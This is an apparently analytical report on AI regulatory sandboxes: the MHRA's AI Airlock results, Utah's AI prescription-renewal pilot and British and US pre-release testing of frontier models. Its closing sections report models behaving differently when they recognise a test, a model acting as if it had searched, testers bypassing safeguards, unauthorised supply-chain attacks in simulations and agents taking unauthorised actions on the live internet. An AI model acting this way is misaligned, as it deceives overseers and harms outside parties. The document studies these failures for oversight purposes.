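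The paper suggests that regulators could allow an agent's release if the share of blocked actions stays below a set level. That share measures how often an agent departs from its plan or breaks one of the listed laws. If a criminal asks for help with a break-in and the planner lists the steps, an executor that follows them exactly might have no blocked actions. An agent could also score badly because it often takes harmless steps the planner didn't foresee. To assess dangerous capabilities, regulators would need to run other tests inside the protected environment. Some of the most informative ones involve retraining the model, which KNOX as described doesn't provide for.

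### From the test to ordinary use

Even reliable test results may not hold after release, partly because the users may be different. Nurses who volunteer for a trial of the triage tool know that it makes mistakes and may check it more carefully than colleagues who get it a year later. Standard tests can also miss errors. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a study in which language models trained to sound warm made errors such as giving unsafe medical advice 10 to 30 percentage points more often, yet scored about as well on standard tests as more reliable models. According to the same report, models now more often distinguish tests from real use, so they may behave differently when they recognise a test.

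OpenAI could check its simulations' forecasts after release, which allowed an unusually direct comparison between tests and real use. When a problem became at least 1.5 times more or less frequent between models, the simulation predicted the direction of the change correctly 84% of the time. For the kinds of forbidden content that OpenAI's usual set of difficult prompts also covers, the simulation predicted the direction correctly in 92% of cases, compared with 54% for the prompts. The simulation's estimates of how often a problem would occur were usually within a factor of two to five of the actual rate.

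For GPT-5.4, though, the forecasts were no better overall than assuming the model would misbehave as often as its predecessor. The worst error was in predicting how often it would use the web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had searched for something. Williams and colleagues predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the real figure was 35.2. Most of the largest errors came from differences between the simulated and real environments, which better engineering may reduce.

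Simulation is much harder when an agent uses tools, because its behaviour depends on the files and services it finds, and a tester can't run an unreleased agent on a hospital's live network. OpenAI's researchers had another language model imitate the tools' responses, using about 120,000 coding sessions by the company's staff. They then showed a third model pairs of real and simulated sessions and asked which was real. At first, it mistook the simulated session for the real one 11.6% of the time. After the researchers gave the imitator copies of the code, past tool responses and other help, the figure rose to 49.5%, about what guessing would produce. This is promising for coding, but an authority would need similar records from hospitals before it could do the same for the maintenance agent.

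Products also change after the test. *Why we should regulate AI before development*, an early article from the think tank Centre for Future Generations, warned that further training or added tools could make a model dangerous after it had passed its tests. It said that retraining a model to remove its safeguards could cost as little as $200. Smaller changes also matter. In OpenAI's data, the frequency of a typical problem varied more while one model was in use than between that model and the next, perhaps partly because the company kept adjusting its instructions to the model.

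A sandbox plan could require the company to repeat important tests after any substantial change, but somebody has to notice the change. An authority could use a fingerprint of the weights to detect that the hospital agent was running on a new model, but not that the company had given the existing model an administrator's password.

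## What completed sandboxes have found

Britain's regulator of medicines and medical devices, the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA), has run two rounds of a sandbox for medical AI called the AI Airlock and published long reports on both. Eleven products completed the two rounds, and British clinics were already using at least two of them. The MHRA learned a good deal from these products, but it is much harder to tell whether patients are safer as a result.

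### How the Airlock chooses and tests products

The MHRA created the Airlock to find out where its rules don't fit AI. Those rules were mostly written for devices that stay the same after approval and behave predictably, which many AI products don't. The agency therefore looked for products that raised an unsolved regulatory problem. According to its *AI Airlock Sandbox Pilot Programme Report* (2025), it chose among eligible applicants based on whether their product might benefit patients, was innovative, raised a regulatory challenge and was ready for a trial, not on how much harm the product could do.

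About 40 developers applied to the pilot, most of them companies with no more than 50 employees. The MHRA chose five. One became insolvent, and the other four finished in March 2025. They signed terms of engagement that weren't legally binding, and each had a case manager at the agency.

The Airlock has three kinds of test. In a "simulation", experts discuss a product in a workshop and may never see it run. In a virtual test, the developer runs the software on real or artificial data outside normal care. In a real-world test, as the pilot defined it, the software runs in a hospital but doctors don't use its output to make decisions about patients. This protects patients during the test, but nobody sees what happens when a doctor acts on a wrong answer. Utah's prescription pilots go further, because patients take medication that an AI has prescribed.

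Neither round could end in approval or refusal. Developers certify the lowest-risk devices themselves, and independent organisations called approved bodies check riskier ones, whether or not a device has been through the Airlock.

### The pilot's four products

AutoMedica's SmartGuideline answers medical questions with a language model. Before answering, it looks up relevant passages in national clinical guidelines, a technique called retrieval-augmented generation. The project tested it and a baseline model on 436 questions. The baseline invented information in 23 answers and SmartGuideline in none. This is good evidence that the technique helps. But by the calculation for rare harm, 436 answers with no invented information are still compatible with a failure rate of about 0.7%, even if the questions were typical of those doctors will ask.

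Philips was developing a model that writes the "impression", the part of a radiology report that summarises the important findings. It wanted to know whether artificial reports could help test such a product, so it had a language model write 4,000 of them. A second model graded the impressions. To check this grader, Philips put five kinds of error, such as swapping left and right, into each of 20 real and 20 artificial reports.

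Two radiologists also compared 20 real reports with their artificial counterparts. Their scores showed no significant agreement on any question, and they tended to disagree about how professional the language of the real reports was. The MHRA suggested that the sample might have been too small or the radiologists' instructions not detailed enough. It also warned that when one language model grades another, both may make the same errors. A regulator that relies on automated grading would need an independent check on the grader, and based on the Philips project, having two experts review 20 reports probably isn't enough.

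The MHRA says in its account of the Philips tests that they don't imply any deficiency in the product. This disclaimer probably makes companies more willing to take part, but it also means a hospital can't use the results to judge whether the product is safe.

The third developer, OncoFlow, which works with cancer records, compared ways of explaining a model's output to doctors, patients and regulators. Workshop participants found several of these methods promising and wanted clearer guidance from the MHRA on how developers should use them.

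The finding closest to a danger came from the fourth product, a monitoring system called FAMOS made by Newton's Tree. It checks other companies' AI devices for poor data, declining performance and signs that staff trust a device too much. The project reviewed 180 reports at two hospitals and found a pattern of over-reliance on the AI at one of them. Tiredness, time pressure, distraction and differences in experience contributed. A test on stored records would have missed this, because the problem lay in how people used the device. The MHRA wrote that over-reliance could raise the risk of harm if nobody addressed it, but didn't report in its summary of the findings whether the hospital had addressed it.

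The developers had to bring their own data and testing environments for the virtual tests. In *How the AI Airlock is charting a path for regulating AI* (2025), the MHRA described the testing as only a "snapshot" of the developers' wider efforts to validate their products. It also acknowledged that the pilot had run on a tight schedule.

### Seven products in the second phase

The second phase ran from April 2025 to May 2026. The MHRA chose seven products from 51 applications, according to its *AI Airlock Sandbox Phase 2 Programme Report* (2026). Developers ran the software for three of the products, while experts discussed the other four only in workshops.

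| Product | What it does | How the Airlock examined it |
|---|---|---|
| TORTUS | Transcribes consultations and drafts clinical notes | Software test on simulated and real consultations |
| Safe Summarisation | Drafts summaries of hospital stays | Software test on artificial notes |
| PANProfiler Colorectal | Detects faulty DNA repair in bowel cancers from images of tissue | Software test on stored images |
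| Nu | Coaches users of a weight-loss app | Workshop |
| Octopath | Finds dividing cells in images of tumours | Workshop |
| Eye2Gene | Predicts which gene has caused an eye disease | Workshop |
| DeepX AI | Sorts skin lesions that might be cancer | Workshop |

The MHRA helped shape the questions and advised on methods. According to its *AI Airlock Sandbox Phase 2 Case Study Report* (2026), the developers carried out all the virtual and real-world testing, analysed the results and wrote the case studies. The Airlock therefore went well beyond checking paperwork for these three products, but the regulator still depended on what the developers reported.

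In the second phase, the MHRA used the term "real-world" even for tests on stored or artificial data, so all three software products counted as having had real-world tests. However, PANProfiler's developer wrote that it had done no testing in a real clinical environment. NHS England, which runs the health service in England and developed Safe Summarisation, used only artificial patient notes. Only TORTUS ran its test on consultations as they came in from working clinics.

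The workshops were better suited to questions about the law than to finding faults. Numan, the company behind Nu, wanted to know when a wellness coach becomes a medical device. Participants thought that general advice about diet clearly counted as wellness, but that explaining a particular person's blood tests came much closer to medicine. For example, telling users that they seem to have iron deficiency anaemia is more medical than telling them that their haemoglobin is low. Participants doubted that a disclaimer would make much difference if the product encouraged people to rely on such explanations.

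Numan had built a prototype for the workshop and filled it with invented patient data, but technical problems prevented a live demonstration. The participants also ran out of time to discuss Aegis, the software Numan uses to check Nu's messages for safety. The workshop may well help the MHRA write better guidance on borderline products, but it provided no evidence about how often Nu gives bad advice.

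Two other workshops raised the problem that a regulator may be unable to measure errors because the correct answer is unknown. Genetic tests are inconclusive in over 40% of the inherited eye diseases that Eye2Gene covers, so there is often no way to check its prediction. Octopath's developers reported that it found 32% more dividing cells than pathologists did, and that a chemical marker supported a high proportion of the extra ones. A regulator that counts every disagreement with a pathologist as an error may therefore penalise a product for correct results.

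### What TORTUS added to doctors' notes

The most worrying numbers came from TORTUS, which transcribes a consultation and uses a language model to draft a note for the patient's record. The doctor must review the draft before saving it. The company treats the product as a documentation aid and has certified it as a Class I device, the lowest-risk class.

The company wanted to know how often the notes contained something nobody had said that could influence treatment. It split each note into short passages and checked each passage against the transcript and anything the doctor had typed in. A language model then judged whether each unsupported passage could affect a diagnosis, a prescription or another clinical decision. A note counted as out of scope if the model judged that at least one unsupported passage could.

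TORTUS tested its two existing safeguards separately and together. One, the Shell, looks for unsupported statements and removes or corrects them. The other, the Context Guardrail, is meant to stop users from typing instructions that take the product beyond its purpose, such as a request for a treatment plan.

| Safeguards switched on | Simulated notes out of scope | Real notes out of scope |
|---|---|---|
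| Neither | 56% | 39% |
| Context Guardrail only | 42% | 30% |
| Shell only | 13% | 17% |
| Both | 10% | 20% |

The Shell clearly worked in both settings. The Context Guardrail helped in the simulation but had no significant effect on real notes. In every simulated consultation, the testers had added an instruction designed to change the model's behaviour, whereas real users rarely try to manipulate the product. The guardrail may still be worth having in case somebody does, but a regulator that saw only the simulated results would have overestimated how much it helps in ordinary use.

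Even with both safeguards on, one real note in five contained at least one unsupported passage that the grading model rated as potentially affecting care. In a separate exercise, the company sorted 53,681 live notes by medical specialty over seven days. If a fifth of those had the same problem, that would be more than 10,000 notes in a week.

The seriousness of this depends on what the passages contained. One simulated note recorded advice about when to seek urgent help that the doctor had never given. Another recorded that the patient had never worked with asbestos, which could lead a later doctor to rule out the right disease. Errors about diagnosis or medication were rarer. With both safeguards on, 0.3% of simulated notes contained diagnosis errors and 1% contained medication errors. The figures also depend on a language model's judgement, and the Philips project had just shown why that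 calls for caution.

The main protection left is the doctor who reviews the note. With both safeguards on, an average of about 99% of the passages in a real note were supported, so a doctor could read many passages before finding a mistake. Workshop participants warned that doctors may check less carefully as they come to trust a product. The clinicians in the Airlock said they couldn't guarantee more than 99% accuracy in their own notes. TORTUS might therefore be no worse than the doctors it helps, but the test didn't compare the two.

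The company concluded that errors like these could move TORTUS into Class IIa, where an approved body would have to check the product. It didn't propose an error rate at which TORTUS should be reclassified. The MHRA recommended clearer guidance on keeping products within their stated purpose. In their accounts, neither the MHRA nor the company mentions any reclassification, restriction or recall. The company built a platform for testing its safeguards on live consultations without storing patient data, and acknowledged that it might need further safeguards.

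This is the best example so far of a sandbox revealing a problem that outsiders would have struggled to find. It also shows why the third premise matters. The MHRA has legal powers over medical devices, but the Airlock had no threshold that would have required the agency to consider using them.

### The disease that the monitoring missed

NHS England used the Airlock to test how it would keep Safe Summarisation safe as the product changed. The prototype relies on other companies' language models, so it will need updating whenever a supplier replaces one. The team wanted to use a predetermined change control plan, in which a developer agrees in advance which updates it may make, what evidence each needs and when it must reverse an update.

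In one test, the team replaced Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet with the newer Claude Sonnet 4.6. The summaries became more complete and more concise but harder to read, apparently because the new model packed in more information. Adding a few sentences to the instructions also changed the summaries. They became more complete when the team told the model to write as a senior consultant, and easier to read when it told the model to write as an administrative assistant. A regulator that tracks only changes of model would therefore miss changes to the instructions that also affect the output.

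Another test introduced an invented disease halfway through four weeks of notes to see whether the monitoring would detect the change, but it didn't. The model that wrote the summaries could infer roughly what the disease was from the symptoms around it, and the model that graded them had no more information about the disease than the first. The monitoring detected the change only when the team removed the symptoms and other context, which made the summaries less complete.

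The missed change did little damage because the model could still summarise the notes. But the same monitoring might also miss a change that the model handles badly. NHS England concluded that it would do better to watch for unexpected terms in the notes themselves and to get quick feedback from users.

The team also found that when it ran the same notes through the system 500 times, the scores for completeness varied widely. As an alternative way of grading, the team worked with clinicians to write 49 questions that a good summary should answer. A language model answers each question twice, once from the original notes and once from the summary, and software compares the answers. If the notes mention an allergy and the summary doesn't, the comparison should reveal the omission. This seems more useful to a regulator than a general score because it shows which information is missing.

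A planned test of whether doctors would come to rely too much on the summaries didn't go ahead because the product had no established users and the team ran out of time. NHS England called its approach to updates plausible but not proven in live conditions.

PANProfiler's results were more reassuring. Its developer, Panakeia, tested it on images from 791 patients in Leeds, and the person who ran the software didn't know the laboratory results. It detected about 98% of the cases with faulty DNA repair and cleared about 94% of the rest. Because the fault is uncommon, only 71% of its positive results were right. Panakeia also showed that an update had raised the share of cases with a definite result from 54% to 81% without changing the product's purpose. Panakeia's main complaint was that the rules didn't make clear whether such an improvement needs a new assessment. All the images came from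 one hospital, so the results may not hold elsewhere.

### Learning by the regulator and protection of the public

The second phase led to 31 recommendations, many for the MHRA itself. They include guidance on how to show that human oversight works, which updates count as significant, and how developers can check that a product still does only what it is supposed to do. The agency has passed its findings to the National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare, which is advising it on a new regulatory framework.

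While the MHRA was preparing its report on the Airlock's second phase, the government published draft regulations with formal provisions for predetermined change control plans, one of the areas the Airlock studied. The provisions would apply only to products that approved bodies check, which leaves out Class I devices such as TORTUS. The MHRA doesn't say whether the Airlock prompted the provisions.

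The research agency Woodnewton evaluated the second phase independently. Participants were very satisfied with how the MHRA ran it and valued the chance to talk openly with the regulator. Their most consistent complaint was that the work hadn't yet led to clear guidance. Technical experts also thought tests should last six to twelve months; those in the second phase lasted about five. The evaluation covered how well the programme ran, its lessons and how it could grow. Like the studies of fintech funding, it didn't measure whether the sandbox had prevented any harm.

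The MHRA can cite particular findings from the Airlock and the recommendations that came from them, so the evidence that it learned from the sandbox is strong. The evidence that the Airlock protected patients is mostly indirect. Better guidance may prevent harm later, and a developer that has measured its error rate has a better chance of reducing it. But the only company to leave in either round was the one that became insolvent, and the Airlock's record contains no clear case in which a test kept a dangerous product from patients.

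This has at least two possible explanations. The developers may have been careful and their products reasonably safe, so there was little to stop. That would fit a voluntary scheme with hand-picked participants. Or the tests may have been too short, and too focused on regulatory questions, to find the worst problems. Four of the seven products in the latest round never had a software test, which fits this second explanation. The published results aren't enough to determine how much each contributed.

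### The mental health Airlock

On 23 November 2026 the MHRA launched a separate Airlock for mental health products with the National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE), which advises the health service on what treatments to use. The MHRA's *AI in Mental Health Airlock to support safe innovation* (2026) invites developers to apply, so there are no results yet. The project is part of a programme funded by the Wellcome charity and will draw on clinicians and people who have experienced mental illness.

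It is meant to work out what evidence these products need, what safeguards are appropriate and how NICE should evaluate them. The products could include therapy chatbots and virtual reality treatments that use AI. The MHRA cites research in which 37% of adults had used an AI chatbot to support their mental health or wellbeing.

Many of those people may have used chatbots that aren't medical devices and so fall outside the MHRA's powers. The Nu workshop showed how hard it can be to decide which chatbots are medical devices. A developer that markets its chatbot as a therapist has much more reason to join the new Airlock than one whose general chatbot people happen to use that way.

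### Germany, Spain and Norway

Germany simulated an AI Act sandbox to try out the procedures before opening a real one. The Bundesnetzagentur, the federal regulator for telecommunications and energy networks, started the simulation in May 2025 with the federal data protection commissioner and the digital ministry of the state of Hesse. The final report came out in March 2026.

The project followed two cases of medical AI. According to the Bundesnetzagentur, the work led to a document explaining what the AI Act's high-risk rules require of medical devices that use AI. The document should help other developers, and the officials presumably learned a lot by writing it. In its public summary, the agency doesn't say whether anyone ran the software in either case or found a danger, or whether a developer changed or dropped a project. The exercise was meant to test the sandbox's own procedures,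 so it would be unfair to count the lack of a reported danger against it.

German companies could also apply to the pilots run by EUSAIR, the EU project that tried out the Configurator. The pilots had room for up to 90 cases between October 2025 and June 2026, in real or simulated environments. If EUSAIR publishes the failures along with the successes, the pilots could eventually provide better evidence of how often sandbox tests find serious faults than two cases can.

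Spain and Norway have worked with real companies. Spain's first round included 12 systems, more than the number of products in either round of the Airlock, but that number doesn't show how many had a serious fault or whether any company held its product back after the tests. Answering those questions for either country would require results for each project, including who ran the software and what the developer did next.

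## Utah's prescription pilots and the call to halt one

An AI system has been renewing prescriptions for patients in Utah since December 2025, under a sandbox agreement that waives state licensing rules. In April 2026 most members of the state's medical licensing board asked the state to suspend the pilot, but the state refused. The state has published the agreement, the board's letter and its own reply, so outsiders can see how officials handled the request.

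### How Utah waives its rules

The Utah legislature created the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy within the state's Department of Commerce in 2024. Its job is to study how people use AI, protect the public and foster innovation. It can sign a "regulatory mitigation agreement" with a company, which changes how particular rules apply to an AI product for a limited time. According to the office's *Frequently Asked Questions*, it has to work with the agency that regulates the industry to grant one. JD Supra's *Utah Approves AI for Prescription Refill Process* mentions two earlier agreements, one for a mental health app that schools can offer teenagers and one for a tool that helps diagnose dental conditions.

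In October 2025 the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy signed an agreement with the state's Division of Professional Licensing and Doctronic, which runs a medical chatbot and a telehealth service. Doctronic's AI has no licence to prescribe, so the division promised not to take action against the company for letting the AI renew prescriptions. The division made a similar promise to doctors whose names appear on the renewals. The office's published text, *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), protects the company only if it follows the agreed procedures. Federal law still applies, and patients can still sue if the AI harms them.

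Doctronic must send the office a monthly report on how many requests the AI accepted and refused, how often doctors agreed with it, and what users complained about. It must also report any patient harm it learns of. The agreement lasts 12 months and can be extended once by up to 12 more, compared with the ten years possible under the SANDBOX Act.

Either side can end the agreement at any time, for any reason. This gives Utah more power than an EU sandbox authority has, because Doctronic's AI can't lawfully prescribe without the waiver. If the office cancelled the agreement, the division could treat the AI's next prescription renewal as unlicensed practice.

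### How the AI renews a prescription

Suppose a woman who takes lisinopril for high blood pressure has run out of refills. She proves her identity online and photographs her pill bottle, and the system checks a national prescription database. The AI then asks about side effects, allergies, other medicines and recent changes in her health. If it finds no problem, it can send her pharmacy a renewal for 30, 60 or 90 days. If her answers conflict or her case is complicated, it refers her to a doctor. The AI can't start a new treatment or change her dose.

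The pilot began with 192 drugs, according to *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026), a paper in JAMA Health Forum. They included common treatments for high blood pressure, diabetes and depression, but no controlled substances or injections. Clinicians advising the state had some riskier drugs removed before the launch, but blood thinners and flecainide stayed on the list. Flecainide treats irregular heartbeats but can also cause dangerous ones.

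Under the agreement, doctors' checks become lighter in three phases. For the first 250 patients, a doctor reviews every renewal before it goes to the pharmacy. For the next 1,000, a doctor reviews every decision afterwards. In the third phase, doctors review 5–10% of renewals each month.

If doctors found no dangerous mistakes among the first 250 patients, the failure rate could still be as high as about 1.2% under the calculation for rare harm. Finding none among all 1,250 patients would lower that limit to about 0.24%, but 1,000 of them could have started taking the medicine before a doctor reviewed the decision.

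The first phase also covers little more than one patient per drug on average, and some drugs are far more common than others. The AI could handle a common drug like lisinopril perfectly and reach the second phase before anyone had seen it handle a rarer one like flecainide. Becker's Hospital Review's *AI begins renewing prescriptions in Utah* describes a better check, in which doctors review the first 250 prescriptions in each class of medication, whereas the agreement counts 250 patients in total.

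In the third phase, the doctors could easily miss rare mistakes. Suppose the AI handles 10,000 renewals in a month and makes ten dangerous mistakes. A random 5% sample has about a 40% chance of including at least one, and a 10% sample about a 65% chance. Monthly sampling can reveal that the AI has become much worse, but it can't protect most of the patients affected by rare mistakes.

The agreement lists what Doctronic must measure in each phase, such as how often doctors agree with the AI, but doesn't set a pass mark. The state later told the medical board that the company must show consistent safety before moving to the second phase. Without a pass mark, the office has to decide what counts as consistent safety after it has seen the results.

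### The first five months

About three months after the launch, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy had received two monthly reports and no reports of serious safety incidents. When doctors disagreed with the AI, Doctronic rated the risk as "minor-to-moderate" at most. According to the office's updates page for the pilot, *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, an outside security test also found potential weaknesses that someone could exploit through deliberate misuse. The office concluded that the safeguards greatly limited the risk to typical users and that hard stops prevented the AI from dispensing controlled substances. This is reassuring about ordinary patients, but the security test concerned people who misuse the system on purpose.

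In May the state published results from the first five months, which TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* summarises:

| AI's decision | Share of requests | What the reviewing doctor thought |
|---|---|---|
| Renew the prescription | 72% | Agreed in 91% of cases, wanted more information in 9% |
| Pass the patient to a doctor | 28% | Agreed in 69% of cases, found the AI too cautious in 31% |

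When the first doctor wanted more information about a renewal, a second doctor reviewed it. At least one doctor considered the renewal appropriate in 97% of the cases in which the AI recommended it, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*. Neither doctor would have approved the other 3% or so without more information. Most of these renewals might have been harmless, but the AI would have sent them to a pharmacy if no doctor had checked them.

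The 97% figure is biased upward because the second doctor checked only the renewals that the first had questioned. Nobody checked whether the first doctor had approved others too easily. If two doctors independently reviewed every renewal and each approved 91%, about 99% would get at least one approval, but only 83% would get both.

The results have other limits. Fierce Healthcare describes the sample as small but doesn't give its size, and the reviewers were Doctronic's own doctors. They judged each renewal on the information the AI had gathered, so if a patient forgot to mention a recent hospital stay, the doctor might not know about it. Drug Topics (2026) quotes a related objection, that a pharmacist can measure the blood pressure of someone who wants more lisinopril but the AI can't. The published figures measure agreement between doctors and the AI, not what happened to patients after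 they took the medicine.

Doctronic's co-founder Adam Oskowitz told Fierce Healthcare that the company could "tune the system" to approve more renewals where it had been too cautious. The office said it wasn't rushing to make the system less cautious. A less cautious AI would approve renewals for patients whom the current version passes to a doctor, so the current approval figures would be little evidence of how well it handled those patients.

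### The medical board asks for a halt

On 20 April 2026, 11 of the Utah Medical Licensing Board's 14 members signed a letter calling for the state to suspend the program immediately, pending further discussion. They argued that renewing a prescription is a medical decision (Utah Medical Licensing Board, 2026). A doctor may need to change the dose, notice a side effect or recognise that the medicine no longer works, and patients who keep renewing without an assessment may stay on the wrong treatment for months or years. They also objected that the board had learned of the agreement only after the system was live. They didn't cite an injured patient or a specific mistake by the AI.

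The state refused the next day. In the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026), the heads of the AI office and the licensing division replied that medical professionals had reviewed the pilot before launch and that a doctor was still checking every renewal. They said the AI office could change or cancel the pilot if it missed its safety benchmarks, offered to review the data with the board, and reminded the board that its role was advisory. Both officials had signed the original agreement, so they were answering an objection to their own decision.

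Doctronic said it remained focused on safely expanding access to routine care, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Utah Medical Licensing Board urges state to shut down Doctronic*. In May, Public Citizen (2026) backed the call for suspension. In June, the American College of Physicians (2026) expressed concern about the pilot in a letter urging the board to press for strong safeguards.

The federal Food and Drug Administration (FDA) was another possible check, since it oversees AI that directly affects medical care. Some experts think that includes Doctronic's product, but the company regards the AI as part of medical practice, which states regulate. ABC News' *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* (2026) reported that Doctronic's executives wouldn't say whether they had sought the FDA's permission. The Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026) reported that the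 agency has signalled it doesn't plan to intervene.

The state probably had the better argument about whether to suspend the pilot in April. A doctor was reviewing every renewal, so a suspension would have prevented little harm and stopped the collection of data. But the board would have a much stronger case for a halt once the AI can send renewals to pharmacies before a doctor has seen them, unless the results have improved by then.

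The state replied that the first phase was "already operating safely at the standard of care". Two weeks later, the office wrote that the safety of AI renewals in real-world use "currently cannot be characterized with confidence". Both statements can be true because the doctors' checks protected patients in the first phase. For the same reason, a good safety record in that phase is only weak evidence that the checks are unnecessary.

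### What the state changed instead

The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026), dated 6 May, proposed several changes after members of the medical and pharmacy boards had publicly questioned particular drugs. The office wanted to remove flecainide and similar heart drugs from the list of drugs the AI could renew. Before renewing the blood thinners apixaban or rivaroxaban, the AI would have to ask about unusual bleeding, recent surgery and other warning signs, and pass the patient to a doctor if any answer was yes. Patients would also need current laboratory results and regular appointments with a doctor. The memorandum proposed further checks for steroids and a diuretic.

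The office also found a problem in Doctronic's terms of service. The sandbox agreement preserved patients' right to sue, but the company's terms stated that it "cannot be held liable for medical malpractice" and capped damages at $200 or six months of fees, whichever was greater. The office proposed removing the malpractice clause and lifting the cap for prescription renewals. It would have been better to do this before the first patient used the system.

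The harder question was whether the AI should need a patient's medical records, since the prescription database mostly shows which drugs pharmacies have dispensed and might not show a new diagnosis or worsening kidney function. The office considered requiring either the records or a free video appointment with a doctor, but chose a weaker rule. Doctronic would have to recommend one of the two and record the patient's reason for declining.

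The office had some good reasons. By one estimate, 22% of adults in Utah have no primary care provider, and a strict rule could exclude many of the patients the pilot might help most. Pharmacists in most states can already give emergency refills based on dispensing records. The office also cited an estimate that about 125,000 Americans die each year because they don't take their medicines as prescribed. But easier renewals would address only part of that problem, and the office had no robust evidence yet that the pilot helped.

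The memorandum is less convincing when it plays down the value of medical records. It argues that the state has already excluded the drugs for which records would matter most, but it proposes requiring laboratory results for several drugs still on the list. The office also acknowledged that records are most informative for patients with long-term illnesses, the group the pilot serves.

The State of Utah's *Healthcare AI*, a set of slides prepared for the medical board, lists the removal of one drug, clearer liability terms and an independent evaluation among the improvements to the pilot. The objections therefore made the pilot safer without stopping it. Doctors and pharmacists could recognise the hazard of flecainide from the drug list without testing the AI, and consulting the boards before launch might have removed that hazard months earlier.

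### Who should be able to stop a pilot

The medical board had relevant expertise but no power to stop the pilot, and it says the state didn't consult it before the launch. The office had the reports and could stop the pilot, but it was also trying to show that its sandbox worked. In the Utah Department of Commerce's *Utah and Doctronic Announce Groundbreaking Partnership for AI Prescription Medication Renewals*, the department's head praised "creating a supportive environment for companies like Doctronic AI". This is a good reason to let someone else judge the evidence too, though it doesn't show that the office ignored a danger.

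A veto for the medical board would bring knowledge of drug risks into the decision, but most of the board's members are doctors, who may be reluctant to let software do work that now requires their licence. A fairer rule might require independent clinicians to examine the data before doctors' checks are reduced, and require the office to publish its reasons if it went ahead against their advice.

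Zach Boyd, the office's director, told Fierce Healthcare that the office had formed a joint working group with the board. The slides include a request for the board to help assess existing pilots and about 40 new proposals. Members can now raise objections earlier, but the office and the licensing division still decide whether a pilot continues.

### Acne prescriptions and outside evaluators

On 5 October 2026 Utah went further and approved a pilot that lets an AI issue a patient's first prescription. Nolla Health's system treats acne and can choose only from a short list of medicines applied to the skin. *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (Bruce, 2026) describes another three-stage review. A doctor approves every prescription for the first 100 patients, reviews decisions after they take effect for the next 400, and then checks a weekly sample.

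Even if the AI made no mistakes with 100 patients, its true failure rate could be as high as about 3%. With 500 patients, it could be as high as about 0.6%. Shorter checks are reasonable here because a mistake with an acne cream will usually do less damage than one with a blood thinner. But Nolla's AI has a harder job in one respect. Doctronic's AI renews prescriptions for patients whom a doctor has already diagnosed, whereas Nolla's has to avoid mistaking another skin condition for acne. Doctors reviewing its decisions need enough information to notice such a mistake.

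The state announced other pilots at the same time. *Utah's AI physician experiment expands* (Bruce, 2026) covers projects by Doctronic, Legion, Nolla and August AI, and the involvement of the health systems Intermountain and University of Utah Health. *Utah launches health care AI push with new clinical pilots, outside evaluators* (Stevens, 2026) reports that the new projects also include physical therapy after childbirth.

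Existing pilots may grow as well. Doctronic hopes to add more drugs, possibly including injections for diabetes. Michelle Mello, a health policy scholar at Stanford, had warned of this kind of "scope creep" in JAMA Health Forum, according to TechTarget. Once people have accepted an AI system, its maker may be able to change it substantially with less scrutiny than it faced at the start. The state's slides list Mello as a member of its healthcare AI advisory group, so at least one prominent critic can now raise the issue within that group.

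The outside evaluators could fill several gaps in the Doctronic data. They could ask doctors who do not know what the AI decided to review a random sample of renewals, including ones that the company's doctors had approved. They could compare patients' answers with their medical records and check weeks later whether anyone had needed hospital treatment. They could test the AI with invented patients who leave out something important. The value of these checks will depend on whether the evaluators can choose their own cases and publish bad results without the company's permission.

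Their findings would be most useful before doctors stop checking renewals in advance. Doctronic was still in the first phase seven months after the launch, although in July it expected to move to fully automated renewals soon. It is unclear whether the company had done so by December 2026, or whether the state had extended the original agreement, which was due to expire in late October.

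## Government testing of frontier models before release

Officials in Britain and the United States have examined some frontier models before release, with the developers' permission. Frontier developers in both countries normally don't need the government's agreement to release a model, whereas Doctronic needed Utah's agreement before its AI could lawfully renew a prescription.

### How the testers get access

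In Britain, the AI Security Institute (AISI), which the government set up in 2023, tests frontier models before release. It is a research organisation within the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, not a regulator. *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026) describes AISI's access to leading developers' unreleased models as voluntary. AISI answers to the department and publishes many of its findings.

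CAISI, its American counterpart, is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) in the Department of Commerce. It also depends on developers' cooperation.

Under a voluntary arrangement, the developer decides which version of a model the testers get, when they get it and whether its safeguards are on. This gives the developer a lot of influence over the result, but the arrangement lets testers examine models with their safeguards off, which an ordinary subscription doesn't allow.

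### What AISI tests

The AI Security Institute (AISI) measures models' hacking ability in two main ways. In a capture-the-flag task, a model must find and exploit a weakness in a computer system to retrieve a hidden "flag". A cyber range is a larger exercise in which the model must work its way through a simulated network in many steps. AISI used both on Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026.

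AISI also tests models' safeguards by trying to bypass them. According to The Decoder, AISI's testers took six hours to develop a single method that bypassed GPT-5.5's safeguards on every malicious hacking request OpenAI had flagged. OpenAI then updated the safeguards several times, but a configuration problem prevented AISI from checking whether the final version was effective.

Some of the AI Security Institute's work examines what models do without being asked. On 28 September 2026, it reported that in simulations GPT-6 Astra carried out unauthorised supply-chain attacks more often than earlier OpenAI models did. Such attacks reach a target by tampering with software it relies on.

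The AI Security Institute's (AISI's) own tests have affected outsiders. For example, agents took 19 unauthorised actions on the live internet, 17 by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. AISI's security team discovered them after noticing unusual data transfers on 28 July, according to Mobile Europe. AISI explained that it had deliberately given the agents internet access and disabled the developers' filters to find the most the models could do, so the agents hadn't broken out of a technical sandbox. This was a good way to elicit the models' capabilities but a poor way to protect the people and organisations affected. AISI has since changed its security, and its next major test ran without internet access.

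### The Zero Energy result

The clearest evidence of a dangerous capability that a government tester has produced so far is in the AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy*, published on 1 December 2026. It describes how two OpenAI models broke through the institute's hardest cyber range without human help.

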